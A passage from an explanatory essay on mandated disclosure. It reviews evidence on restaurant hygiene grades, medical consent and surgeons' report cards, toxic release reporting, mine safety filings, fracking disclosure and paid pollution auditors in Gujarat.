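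Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's own model to the rest of Southern California, treating those counties as if they had adopted the Los Angeles rule in 1998. The model estimated that compulsory grades reduced admissions there by about 24%, although no county had changed its grading policy. For Los Angeles, their version of the original analysis gave a reduction of about 27%.

The model also exaggerated the effect because it fitted separate trends for foodborne and other digestive illnesses in Los Angeles, but a single trend for both everywhere else. After grading began, foodborne admissions fell by about 17% and other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9%, both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. When the rest of Southern California served as the comparison group, the model averaged its two trends and treated both illnesses as having fallen there by about 5%.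 Foodborne admissions therefore seemed to have fallen much further in Los Angeles than in the neighbouring counties, and other digestive admissions seemed to have risen much faster. Together, these two errors produced an apparent effect of about 24%. Once each illness could follow its own trend in both areas, the estimate was close to zero.

A smaller effect remained after this correction in the comparison with the rest of California. When Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that the original analysis had left out, the effect shrank to around 10% and could have been due to chance. Adding campylobacter reduced the weight of salmonella in the figures.

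### Spillovers or eggs

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply with the same title as the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have reduced illness in nearby counties, for instance if restaurant chains raised standards at all their branches in the region.

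Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, argued that the outbreak was a much more likely explanation for the regional decline, which had begun in 1994, well before the grades. Grades in Los Angeles were unlikely to affect all of Southern California, which covers more than 55,000 square miles and includes San Diego, 120 miles away. Los Angeles also had more than 20,000 restaurants to inspect, so the cards took months to reach them all, and any benefit to other counties should have come later and been smaller. But Jin and Leslie estimated an effect of the same size across the region from the first quarter of 1998. Infections other than salmonella showed no comparable drop.

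They also added 1993 and 1994 to Jin and Leslie's data, which showed that admissions in Los Angeles and northern California had not moved in parallel before the grades. The north was therefore a poor comparison group. Only admissions in the rest of Southern California had moved in parallel with those in Los Angeles, and compared with that region, the grades had no detectable effect. Handan-Nader and Ho report that Jin and Leslie accepted the corrected model as more trustworthy.

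The spillover explanation is possible but strained, because it requires the Los Angeles grades to have worked about as well in other counties as in Los Angeles, and almost as quickly. San Diego and Riverside counties had also graded their own restaurants for decades, so they had less to gain from a neighbour's new rule. The outbreak explains the same figures without these assumptions.

The evidence therefore no longer supports citing the 20% figure, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the grades. In the corrected comparison with Southern California, the estimated effect of compulsory posting is zero, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%.

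Ho's team later ran a trial in Seattle and the surrounding county. This is a better test because it randomised when restaurants in different areas began to receive grades. It measured reported illnesses, which are more numerous than hospital admissions, and had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in them. It found no evidence of a health benefit, although it too could have missed a smaller benefit.

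### How inspectors arrive at a grade

Without the hospital result, it is harder to know how much of the rise in Los Angeles inspection scores came from cleaner kitchens. Jin and Leslie had relied chiefly on that result to show that kitchens had become cleaner, because they had found signs that inspectors were also being more generous. Before the cards, the distribution of scores followed a smooth curve. Afterwards, scores clustered at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Owners may have aimed for 90 and stopped there, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start of the programme to 83% by 2003.

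Ho's earlier article examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other jurisdictions, mainly San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the letter. The inspectors' numerical scores differed consistently between restaurants, so useful information was lost when only the letter was shown.

New York had the opposite problem. Its grades varied widely, but a restaurant's score in one year was a poor predictor of how clean it would be later. Ho thinks the city's complicated scoring rules are one likely reason. New York adds points for violations, and fewer than 14 points earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. Not keeping hot food hot enough could add 7 to 28 points, depending mostly on how many dishes were too cool. That violation alone could result in an A, a B or a C.

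Scoring also varied between inspectors. A city audit of the 2008 fiscal year, before New York introduced letter grades, looked at 67 inspectors who had each made more than 100 inspections. The average score was 25, but some inspectors averaged 15 and others 50, although the city was supposed to assign inspectors to restaurants at random. On the later grading scale, 15 is a B and 50 is far into the C range.

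New York introduced letter grades in July 2010 and gave restaurants several chances to avoid a bad one. A restaurant that missed an A at its first inspection received no grade until another inspector came, usually about a month later. If it missed an A again, it could display a "grade pending" card until a hearing. These rules protect owners from inconsistent inspectors, but they also mean that a posted grade may reflect the state of a kitchen that had a month to prepare. They also take up inspectors' time. Ho found that the city was diverting inspections from more serious hazards to settle grades, and he found no discernible fall in foodborne illness.

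*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, a working paper on the New York system, is more favourable to grading. It found that restaurants complied better with food safety rules, as measured by their inspection scores, and that the city collected less in fines. The effect on restaurants' sales was unclear and initially close to zero. But Ho questions the reliability of those inspection scores, and the improvement could partly reflect more lenient inspectors.

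### Voluntary grades in Maricopa County

Restaurants in Los Angeles that had to post their grade cards improved their hygiene scores by 4.4 points, and those free to hide them improved by almost as much, 3.25 points. Jin and Leslie warned against reading much into the similarity, and many owners probably expected posting to become compulsory soon. The result is therefore weak evidence that a county can issue grades and leave posting optional.

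Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, introduced voluntary grades in October 2011. When an inspector arrives unannounced, the manager decides whether the restaurant will receive a letter from A to D. If the manager agrees, the county posts the letter on its website and provides a card that the restaurant may choose to display. If the manager refuses, the website lists the restaurant as "not participating" but still shows every violation and the chart for converting violations into a grade.

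The theory of unraveling predicts that nearly everyone will disclose under conditions much like these. The county vouches for the information, the grade is free, and diners can see which restaurants refused. Yet *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of about 65,000 inspections up to March 2013 led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that refused, 49% would have received an A.

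A cost of disclosure cannot fully explain this, because it should deter the worst restaurants from disclosing, not the best. Restaurants that would have earned an A were more likely to accept a grade than those that would have earned a B, which were more likely to accept than the rest. But among the A restaurants, the cleanest were less likely to accept a grade than those that only just qualified. Those with better past inspections and better customer reviews on Yelp were also less likely to accept.

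Bederson and colleagues attribute the pattern to countersignalling, which means staying silent to show that one has no need to boast. A restaurant that barely earns an A gains from the letter because it distinguishes the restaurant from those with a B. An outstanding restaurant already has its reviews, and the letter would group it with restaurants that barely earned an A. The researchers also considered simpler reasons, such as managers having to decide before the inspection, when they are uncertain of the result. Some of these explained part of the variation, but the pattern among the A restaurants remained.

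Jin told the American Economic Association that such a system may not serve diners well, because they have to work out what it means when a restaurant has no grade on display. In one neighbourhood, a research assistant visited 26 restaurants and found grade cards on display in seven, all showing an A. Of the 19 without a card, eight had an A on the county's website, six had a B or C, and five had refused a grade.

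## Medical consent forms and surgeons' report cards

A patient who needs an operation can't switch doctors as easily as a diner can choose another restaurant. The patient usually relies on one doctor to explain the operation and may have only a few days to decide. Two kinds of mandated disclosure are meant to help. Doctors must tell each patient about the treatment they propose, and some American states publish death rates for heart surgery by surgeon and hospital.

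The leading American case on what a doctor must disclose began in 1958, when Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and recommended removing part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not ask about risks, and by his account Spence did not mention any. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients about this risk because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

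In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to give it weight in deciding on the treatment. At the time, most American courts that had recognised a duty to disclose asked what doctors customarily told their patients. Under the *Canterbury* test, a doctor may have to disclose even a small chance of death or serious disability, but need not mention dangers most people already know about, such as infection. The doctor may stay silent in an emergency, or when the information itself would harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse.

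The judges intended the duty both to protect patients from harm they would have avoided by refusing treatment and to respect their right to decide what happens to their own bodies. Telling a patient about a 1% risk that he forgets by evening does not protect him, but it still respects his right to decide. The judges accepted that a doctor meets the duty by making a reasonable effort to explain, even if the patient does not fully understand.

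Damages serve only the first aim. A patient can recover them only if the undisclosed risk materialised and a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment. A doctor who hides a risk that never materialises owes no damages, despite having failed to respect the patient.

### What people understand when they consent

The appeal judges were confident that all but exceptional patients could follow a plain explanation, at least roughly. Most research on this question covers people who join clinical trials, not patients who consent to ordinary treatment. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. For some of the main points, the table gives the share of participants who understood each one, with the range of plausible values.

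| Point | Share who understood | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 71–80% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 69–80% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 68–81% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 64–75% |
| Possible risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57–75% |
| At least one risk, which they had to name | 54.9% | 43–65% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38–68% |
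| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41–63% |

About a quarter of participants did not understand that they could leave the trial, and nearly half did not understand that their treatment would be assigned at random. More than a third did not realise that the treatment might fail to help them, a mistake researchers call the therapeutic misconception.

The true figures may be lower, because people can guess correctly when they choose from a list, and they did worse on several points when they had to answer in their own words. Critically ill participants were less likely to understand the study's benefits or name a risk. People with less education were less likely to understand randomisation and placebos.

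Understanding had not improved over thirty years, although researchers had tried many ways to improve consent. Tam and colleagues suggest that understanding may have reached a ceiling, that trials may have become harder to explain, that investigators may have made too little effort, or that their analysis may have lacked the data to detect an improvement. The first explanation is the least convincing, because they also cite a separate analysis in which better-written forms and longer conversations improved understanding.

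Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies and kept only those that tested people's knowledge with a published questionnaire. They conclude that only a small minority understood randomisation, placebos and risks. That conclusion is too strong for their data, in which the share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in an Argentine study to 96% in one group in an American vaccine trial. With a spread this wide, an average is a poor guide to any particular trial.

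The Argentine study also shows why researchers should test people's knowledge and not just ask whether they feel informed. About 84% of participants recalled reading the whole consent form and 51% rated their knowledge of the study as high, but only 14% showed a high level of knowledge on the test.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients having ordinary treatment probably understand no more than trial participants, because investigators tend to explain more thoroughly than busy doctors. This is plausible for risks, but participants understood randomisation and placebos worst, and neither arises in ordinary treatment. The overall scores from trials may therefore understate how well patients understand their treatment.

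There is less direct evidence on treatment. Researchers at Duke University surveyed 679 people who came to hospital with chest pain, according to HealthDay, and 26% later had bypass surgery or angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery from the inside. Six weeks later, half of the patients who had had either procedure could not recall any specific risks or benefits, Duke Health reported, yet over 90% were satisfied with what they knew. Some may have understood the risks when they agreed and forgotten them afterwards, which would matter much less. Even so, their satisfaction is a poor guide to what their doctors had conveyed.

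Some patients do not want the information. *Risks of elective cardiac surgery*, a survey of 50 people who had had heart surgery, found that 21 would have preferred to hear nothing about risks, and 27 did not want to know about the risk of permanent stroke. The patients answered after surviving the operation, when the warnings may have seemed needless. Still, a doctor who reads such a patient the full list of risks serves neither of the two aims well.

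### What a designed aid adds

A consent form records that a doctor disclosed the risks, while a decision aid, such as a leaflet, video or website, is designed to help someone choose. Under the definition used in *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, an aid must at least set out the options, including doing nothing, and the likely results of each. Many aids also include questions about what matters most to the patient.

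Cochrane's 2024 review of these aids pooled 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, a paper on prenatal testing that summarises the results, people who used an aid scored 12 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100 and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. Aids that helped people work out their own priorities made them more likely to make choices that matched them, and the review found no sign that aids increased anxiety or regret.

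So the limits of consent forms come partly from the forms themselves. The gain is modest, though, and these results concern how well people choose, not whether they end up healthier. Decision aids are meant mainly for cases with no single correct option, where a better choice is one that fits the patient's values. They also take more work than a form, because someone has to write one for each decision and get it to patients before they decide.

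### Published surgical death rates

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking sicker patients.

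Few patients used surgeons' report cards. Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, telephoned 474 people who had had a bypass in the previous year at one of four Pennsylvania hospitals. Only 56 (12%) had known about the state's guide before their operation. Eleven said the ratings had a moderate or major influence on their choice, and four of those eleven could state a rating correctly. Patients cared about surgeons' results, since 58% said they would probably or definitely change surgeons if they learned that theirs had a higher death rate than expected. But many had little time to decide and knew of few other hospitals near home.

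Surgeons had more reason to pay attention. In Schneider and Epstein's earlier survey of Pennsylvania specialists, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. The specialists had little trust in the guide and may have overstated its harm.

Adjusting for illness does not remove the reason to avoid sick patients, because a surgeon can see things that the state's statisticians can't. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying, so the surgeon and the state both expect two deaths. Ten more patients ask for surgery, and the state's data put their risk at 10%, but the surgeon can tell that it is really 20%. If the surgeon accepts them, the expected number of deaths rises to four, but the state's estimate rises only to three. If four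 patients do die, the surgeon's published death rate will be a third above average, although the surgeon is as skilled as before. Even with a perfect adjustment, a cautious surgeon might refuse the ten patients, because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation.

### Who benefited from the report cards

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened, using records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The records covered nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, a method called difference-in-differences.

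Surgeons can usually decline a bypass patient because most bypass operations are not emergencies, but hospitals have less choice about heart attack patients, who arrive by ambulance. If surgeons were avoiding sick people, bypass patients in the two states should have become healthier while heart attack patients did not. The researchers measured illness by what hospitals had charged for each patient's care in the previous year. The table shows how that spending changed between 1990 and 1994, adjusted for inflation.

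| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

In states with report cards, patients who had bypass surgery were healthier as a group than before, while the health of heart attack patients followed the same trend as in other states. In the full model, which allows for other differences between hospitals, the illness severity of bypass patients fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states.

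The report cards also seem to have helped match patients to hospitals. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike in how ill they were, as one would expect if the sickest were going to the hospitals best able to treat them. Teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for good ones, began admitting sicker heart attack patients.

Treatment changed as well. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and all of the increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, the share who had angioplasty fell by at least 1.5 points, from a base of 8.8%. Hospitals also became slower to begin intensive treatment. Hospital spending in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4%.

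Healthier patients had a slightly lower rate of return to hospital with heart failure. Among sicker patients that rate rose by about two percentage points (the average for all heart attack patients in 1994 was 9.4%), and repeat heart attacks became more common. The death rate among sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but not detectably in the other. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had left patients worse off and raised costs.

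Earlier studies of New York credited the report cards with large improvements because they followed only patients who had the operation. When Dranove's team did the same, they also found what looked like an improvement, with deaths within a year of a bypass falling by about one percentage point. But a surgeon can lower that figure without saving anyone by turning away the patients most likely to die, and those patients appear only in data on everyone with the disease.

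The evidence of selection is stronger than the evidence on how much harm it did. The harm to sicker patients is large compared with the change in their treatment. For every 100 of them, about 1.5 fewer had angioplasty and about two more returned to hospital with heart failure, so much of that rise would have to come from slower treatment or from changes that the records do not show. Only two states had report cards of this kind, so some other local change could have affected the results. In a comparison with only the neighbouring states, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but sicker patients still did worse.

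The study also covers at most the first four years, too short a time for poor surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) followed New York hospitals for longer, from 1991 to 1999. Hospitals that the state identified as poor performers lost patients to their competitors, and their adjusted death rates then fell. These rates cover only people who had surgery, so hospitals could also have lowered them by choosing healthier patients. But the patients who left were relatively healthy, which makes that explanation less likely. A few of the hospitals may have had an unlucky year and then returned to normal.

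Surgeons can also respond to a report card that patients never read. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) estimated that learning how they compared with their colleagues improved Pennsylvania surgeons' performance four times as much as the prospect of winning patients did. That fits Schneider and Epstein's survey, in which few patients knew that the ratings existed.

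Other evidence suggests that the ratings did affect which surgeons patients had, perhaps through doctors' referrals. Dana Mukamel and colleagues compared patients' surgeons in New York before and after the reports began. They found that the reports could help patients from racial minorities reach better surgeons, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (2005).

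Dranove's team wanted to keep report cards but suggested that states report on everyone with an illness, instead of only those who have an operation. A hospital that refused to operate on its sickest heart attack patients would then have to count their deaths.

### When advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Money can also bias a doctor's advice. A surgeon may earn a fee for operating, or a drug company may pay a physician who prescribes its products. The usual remedy is to disclose the interest and let the patient decide how much to discount the advice. Patients may not know how much to discount it, which was also a problem for the borrowers who rejected cheaper loans after learning about a broker's pay. Disclosure may also change the advice the doctor gives.

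Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both possibilities with students who guessed the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and relied on advisers who had a better look. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and so did some of their advisers. Other advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and only some of their guessers were told this.

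Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 on average when guessers didn't know about the conflict and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were a little over a dollar higher and they earned less than guessers who didn't know. Advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect, or may feel free to push their own interest once they have given fair warning.

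Later experiments gave mixed results on how general this effect is. The same three researchers found it again in 2011. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that it weakened once players had gained experience and advisers had reputations to protect. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that advisers deceived people about as often with disclosure as without it. All of these experiments were laboratory games with small stakes, whereas a doctor has professional standards and a continuing relationship with the patient. The experiments are better evidence that disclosure fails to correct biased advice than that disclosure regularly makes the advice worse.

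Disclosure did more good when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that went against the interests of the person they were advising. More advisers turned it down when they would have to disclose it. A doctor can refuse a drug company's money, but a surgeon who is paid for each operation would need a different contract to avoid the conflict.

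## Toxic releases, mine safety and paid auditors

People who live beside a chemical plant have no deal with it to refuse, unlike a patient offered an operation or a borrower offered a loan. Most of them own none of its shares either. If the plant has to publish its pollution figures, they usually benefit only when somebody else acts on the figures, such as an official, a journalist, or an investor who expects the pollution to cost the company money.

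### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The next year a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory.

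The law applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that made, processed or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Each year, a plant had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state how many pounds of the chemical it released into the air, water and land and how many it shipped elsewhere as waste. The EPA publishes the figures by factory and chemical. Before the law, nobody had a national record of toxic emissions.

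The first figures on toxic releases came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995), an event study, found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported high releases. On the day the figures came out, the reporting companies lost an average of about $4.1 million each in stock value, relative to the market. Investors had presumably expected less pollution, and therefore lower costs for clean-up, lawsuits and future regulation.

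Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, followed the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the first toxic release figures were published. These companies later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Managers may have been responding to investors, but there are other explanations. A company with surprisingly high figures probably also heard from campaigners, local officials and its own embarrassed staff. And if its emissions were unusually high in 1987, the year the figures covered, they would probably have fallen anyway.

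Reported toxic releases in the United States fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999 while the economy grew, according to the Brookings Institution article *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* By 1997 the EPA was calling the Toxics Release Inventory one of its most effective requirements. But the inventory began everywhere at once and has no earlier data, so researchers can't tell whether emissions were already falling or compare the reporting plants with similar plants that didn't report. Other policies also changed. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a voluntary programme that asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals. The economist Linda Bui noted in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the existing research consisted mainly of event studies of share prices.

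### Pounds reported and pollution measured

The inventory's headline total adds up pounds of chemicals that differ widely in toxicity. If a plant that releases 100,000 pounds of a solvent a year switches to 20,000 pounds of another that is ten times as harmful per pound, its reported total falls by 80% but the potential harm doubles. The total also doesn't account for how many people breathe the air near the plant. The EPA publishes the amount of each chemical, so an expert can weight the amounts by toxicity, but a newspaper that ranks polluters by total pounds may misidentify the most harmful ones.

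Plants also report their own figures, and the law lets them estimate releases without measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. Measured concentrations did not always fall when plants reported large reductions. This does not prove that any particular report was false, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report.

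Their second test looked for signs of invented numbers. Under Benford's law, which many large collections of measurements follow, 1 is the first digit about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed a similar pattern, but the plants' reports did not, which suggests that plants reported those two chemicals inaccurately. The test does not show whether the reported figures were too low or too high.

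The reports may have improved since. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law and found that the lead figures had become more accurate over time. But independent measurements still sometimes differ from official figures. Oil & Gas Watch, a news site run by an environmental campaign group, reported on a study of benzene at refineries that put actual emissions at up to 28 times the reported amount. The reported amounts came from a different EPA inventory, which also depends largely on companies' estimates.

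Publishing details of hazardous sites also creates a security risk. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the EPA and other agencies took information off their websites because they feared it could help attackers choose a target (Beierle 2003, *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*).

### Mine safety records in company reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, added a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law otherwise mostly about banks. Listed companies that own American mines must now report their serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If a federal inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, the company must file a Form 8-K within four business days, even if the facts are too minor to interest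 an ordinary investor.

All of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines, had published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. Researchers could therefore test whether publishing the same information in another place has any effect.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used difference-in-differences on data from 2002 to 2013 to compare mines owned by the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Safety citations per inspection hour fell by 11% at the covered mines relative to the others. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or kept one off work for at least a week, fell by about 13%. In one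 estimate, the reduction was 0.196 injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 full-time miners.

A fall in citations could mean that inspectors had become more lenient, as some Los Angeles restaurant inspectors apparently had. But citations for minor violations, which companies did not have to disclose, fell as well, and they should have risen if inspectors had been recording serious violations as minor ones to spare companies. The injury figures are harder to manipulate, because the researchers left out minor injuries and companies face severe penalties for hiding serious ones.

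Another worry is that listed companies may have reacted more strongly than private ones to the disaster itself. Christensen and colleagues checked how the two groups had responded to the 2006 Sago mine disaster, after which Congress passed a safety law that covered every mine, and found that they had responded alike. The two groups had also followed similar trends before 2010, and the results barely changed when the researchers matched mines by size and type. Listed companies did not start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often, though they became somewhat more likely to close the mines with the highest injury rates.

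The improvement had a cost. Coal output per hour worked fell by 7.1% at covered mines relative to the others. The researchers assumed a wage of $25 an hour, output of four tons an hour and a price of $50 a ton, so labour costs

25 ÷ (4 × 50) = 12.5% of revenue.

A 7.1% loss of productivity therefore costs about 0.9% of revenue. Christensen and colleagues did not weigh this cost against the value of the injuries avoided, but *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* gives some reason to doubt that the safer mines were worth it. That study did not test disclosure. It examined how mines behave after a disaster elsewhere in their state. In the second year after a disaster, productivity was 11% lower and accident rates were between 18% and 80% lower. Using standard estimates of the value of a life and the cost of an injury, the researchers found that the lost output cost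 2.51 times as much as the added safety was worth.

### Why a new audience mattered

An investor could in principle have learned everything from the agency's website, but it took work because the site listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary or joint venture, and nobody had published a full list of the mines each public company owned. Few people visited the site. The company reports gave company-wide totals and reached analysts, fund managers and financial journalists who already read SEC filings.

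Share price changes suggest that some investors had missed the information. Before the rule, when imminent danger orders appeared only on the website, share prices showed no detectable change in the five trading days after an inspector issued one. After the rule, when companies also had to file a Form 8-K, share prices fell by an average of 0.70%. At companies that filed more than once, the average fall was 2.02% after the first filing and 0.55% after later ones, as one would expect if investors learned something new about the company from the first filing. Mutual funds, especially those that promise socially responsible investment, also reduced their holdings in the quarters when companies filed these reports.

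The price evidence is weaker than the injury evidence. The study covers only 206 such filings, and several of the differences are significant only at the 10% level. A fall of 0.70% may also be too small to change how a mine operates.

Managers may have responded for other reasons. Top executives have to certify their company's financial reports, so the rule put the safety record in front of them every quarter. It also made it harder for them, or for a university endowment that owned the shares, to say they had not known about it. Christensen and colleagues cannot separate these effects from pressure by investors. Each explanation depends on executives or investors seeing the figures, rather than on miners or their families reading a company report.

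### Fracking and water quality

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. Spills of the fluid or the salty wastewater can reach nearby streams. As fracking spread, many American states required operators to disclose their wells and the fluids they used, though many let them withhold ingredients they considered trade secrets.

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, examined concentrations of salts typical of fracking in rivers and streams. They found that the disclosure rules reduced fracking's impact on surface water by 9% to 17%. Most of the reduction came from operators polluting less for a given amount of activity. Operators also spilled less wastewater. In a summary of an earlier version, which put the reduction at 9% to 14%, Bonetti and colleagues report that drilling did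 not fall significantly.

This is stronger evidence than the Toxics Release Inventory's totals because it uses measurements of salt in rivers, which operators cannot lower by changing how they report. The main uncertainty is whether the disclosure rules caused the whole improvement, since states worried enough about fracking to require disclosure may also have tightened other rules or inspected wells more often.

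The gains were largest in places with stronger local media, more civic activism and more protests. This fits the researchers' explanation that disclosure helped organised opponents put pressure on operators. When disclosures identify each well, a local group can tell which company to confront. The same database is likely to have less effect in areas without such a group. Advocacy groups used American banks' lending data in a similar way.

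### When the polluter pays the auditor

In all these cases, people had to trust the published facts. Companies do not control what river monitors and mine inspectors record, but many disclosures rely on the company's own figures. A common safeguard is to require an outside auditor to check them. The company usually chooses and pays that auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news.

Since 1996, under an order from its high court, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified outside auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, and an audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

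Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. At most plants, taking and testing the required samples cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

In a two-year experiment with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the auditors' incentives. The study covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

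1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work.
3. Engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

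Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect checks. They could then compare the readings auditors reported with independent readings taken at the same place soon afterwards. The table shows the approximate share of readings, across all pollutants, that were within the legal limit.

| How the plant got its auditor | Auditor's readings | Repeat readings | Difference |
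|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment and central payment | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The changes reduced that share by about four-fifths.

Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for particulate matter from boilers fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a result that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Auditors seem to have reported plausible numbers without measuring anything.

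Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest auditors joining the scheme. The extra income can't explain it either, since a firm could have spent that money on better work for all its clients.

### What the plants did

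About six months after the last audits, an independent survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. The reduction was clear for water pollutants (0.30 standard deviations) but not for air pollutants. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations.

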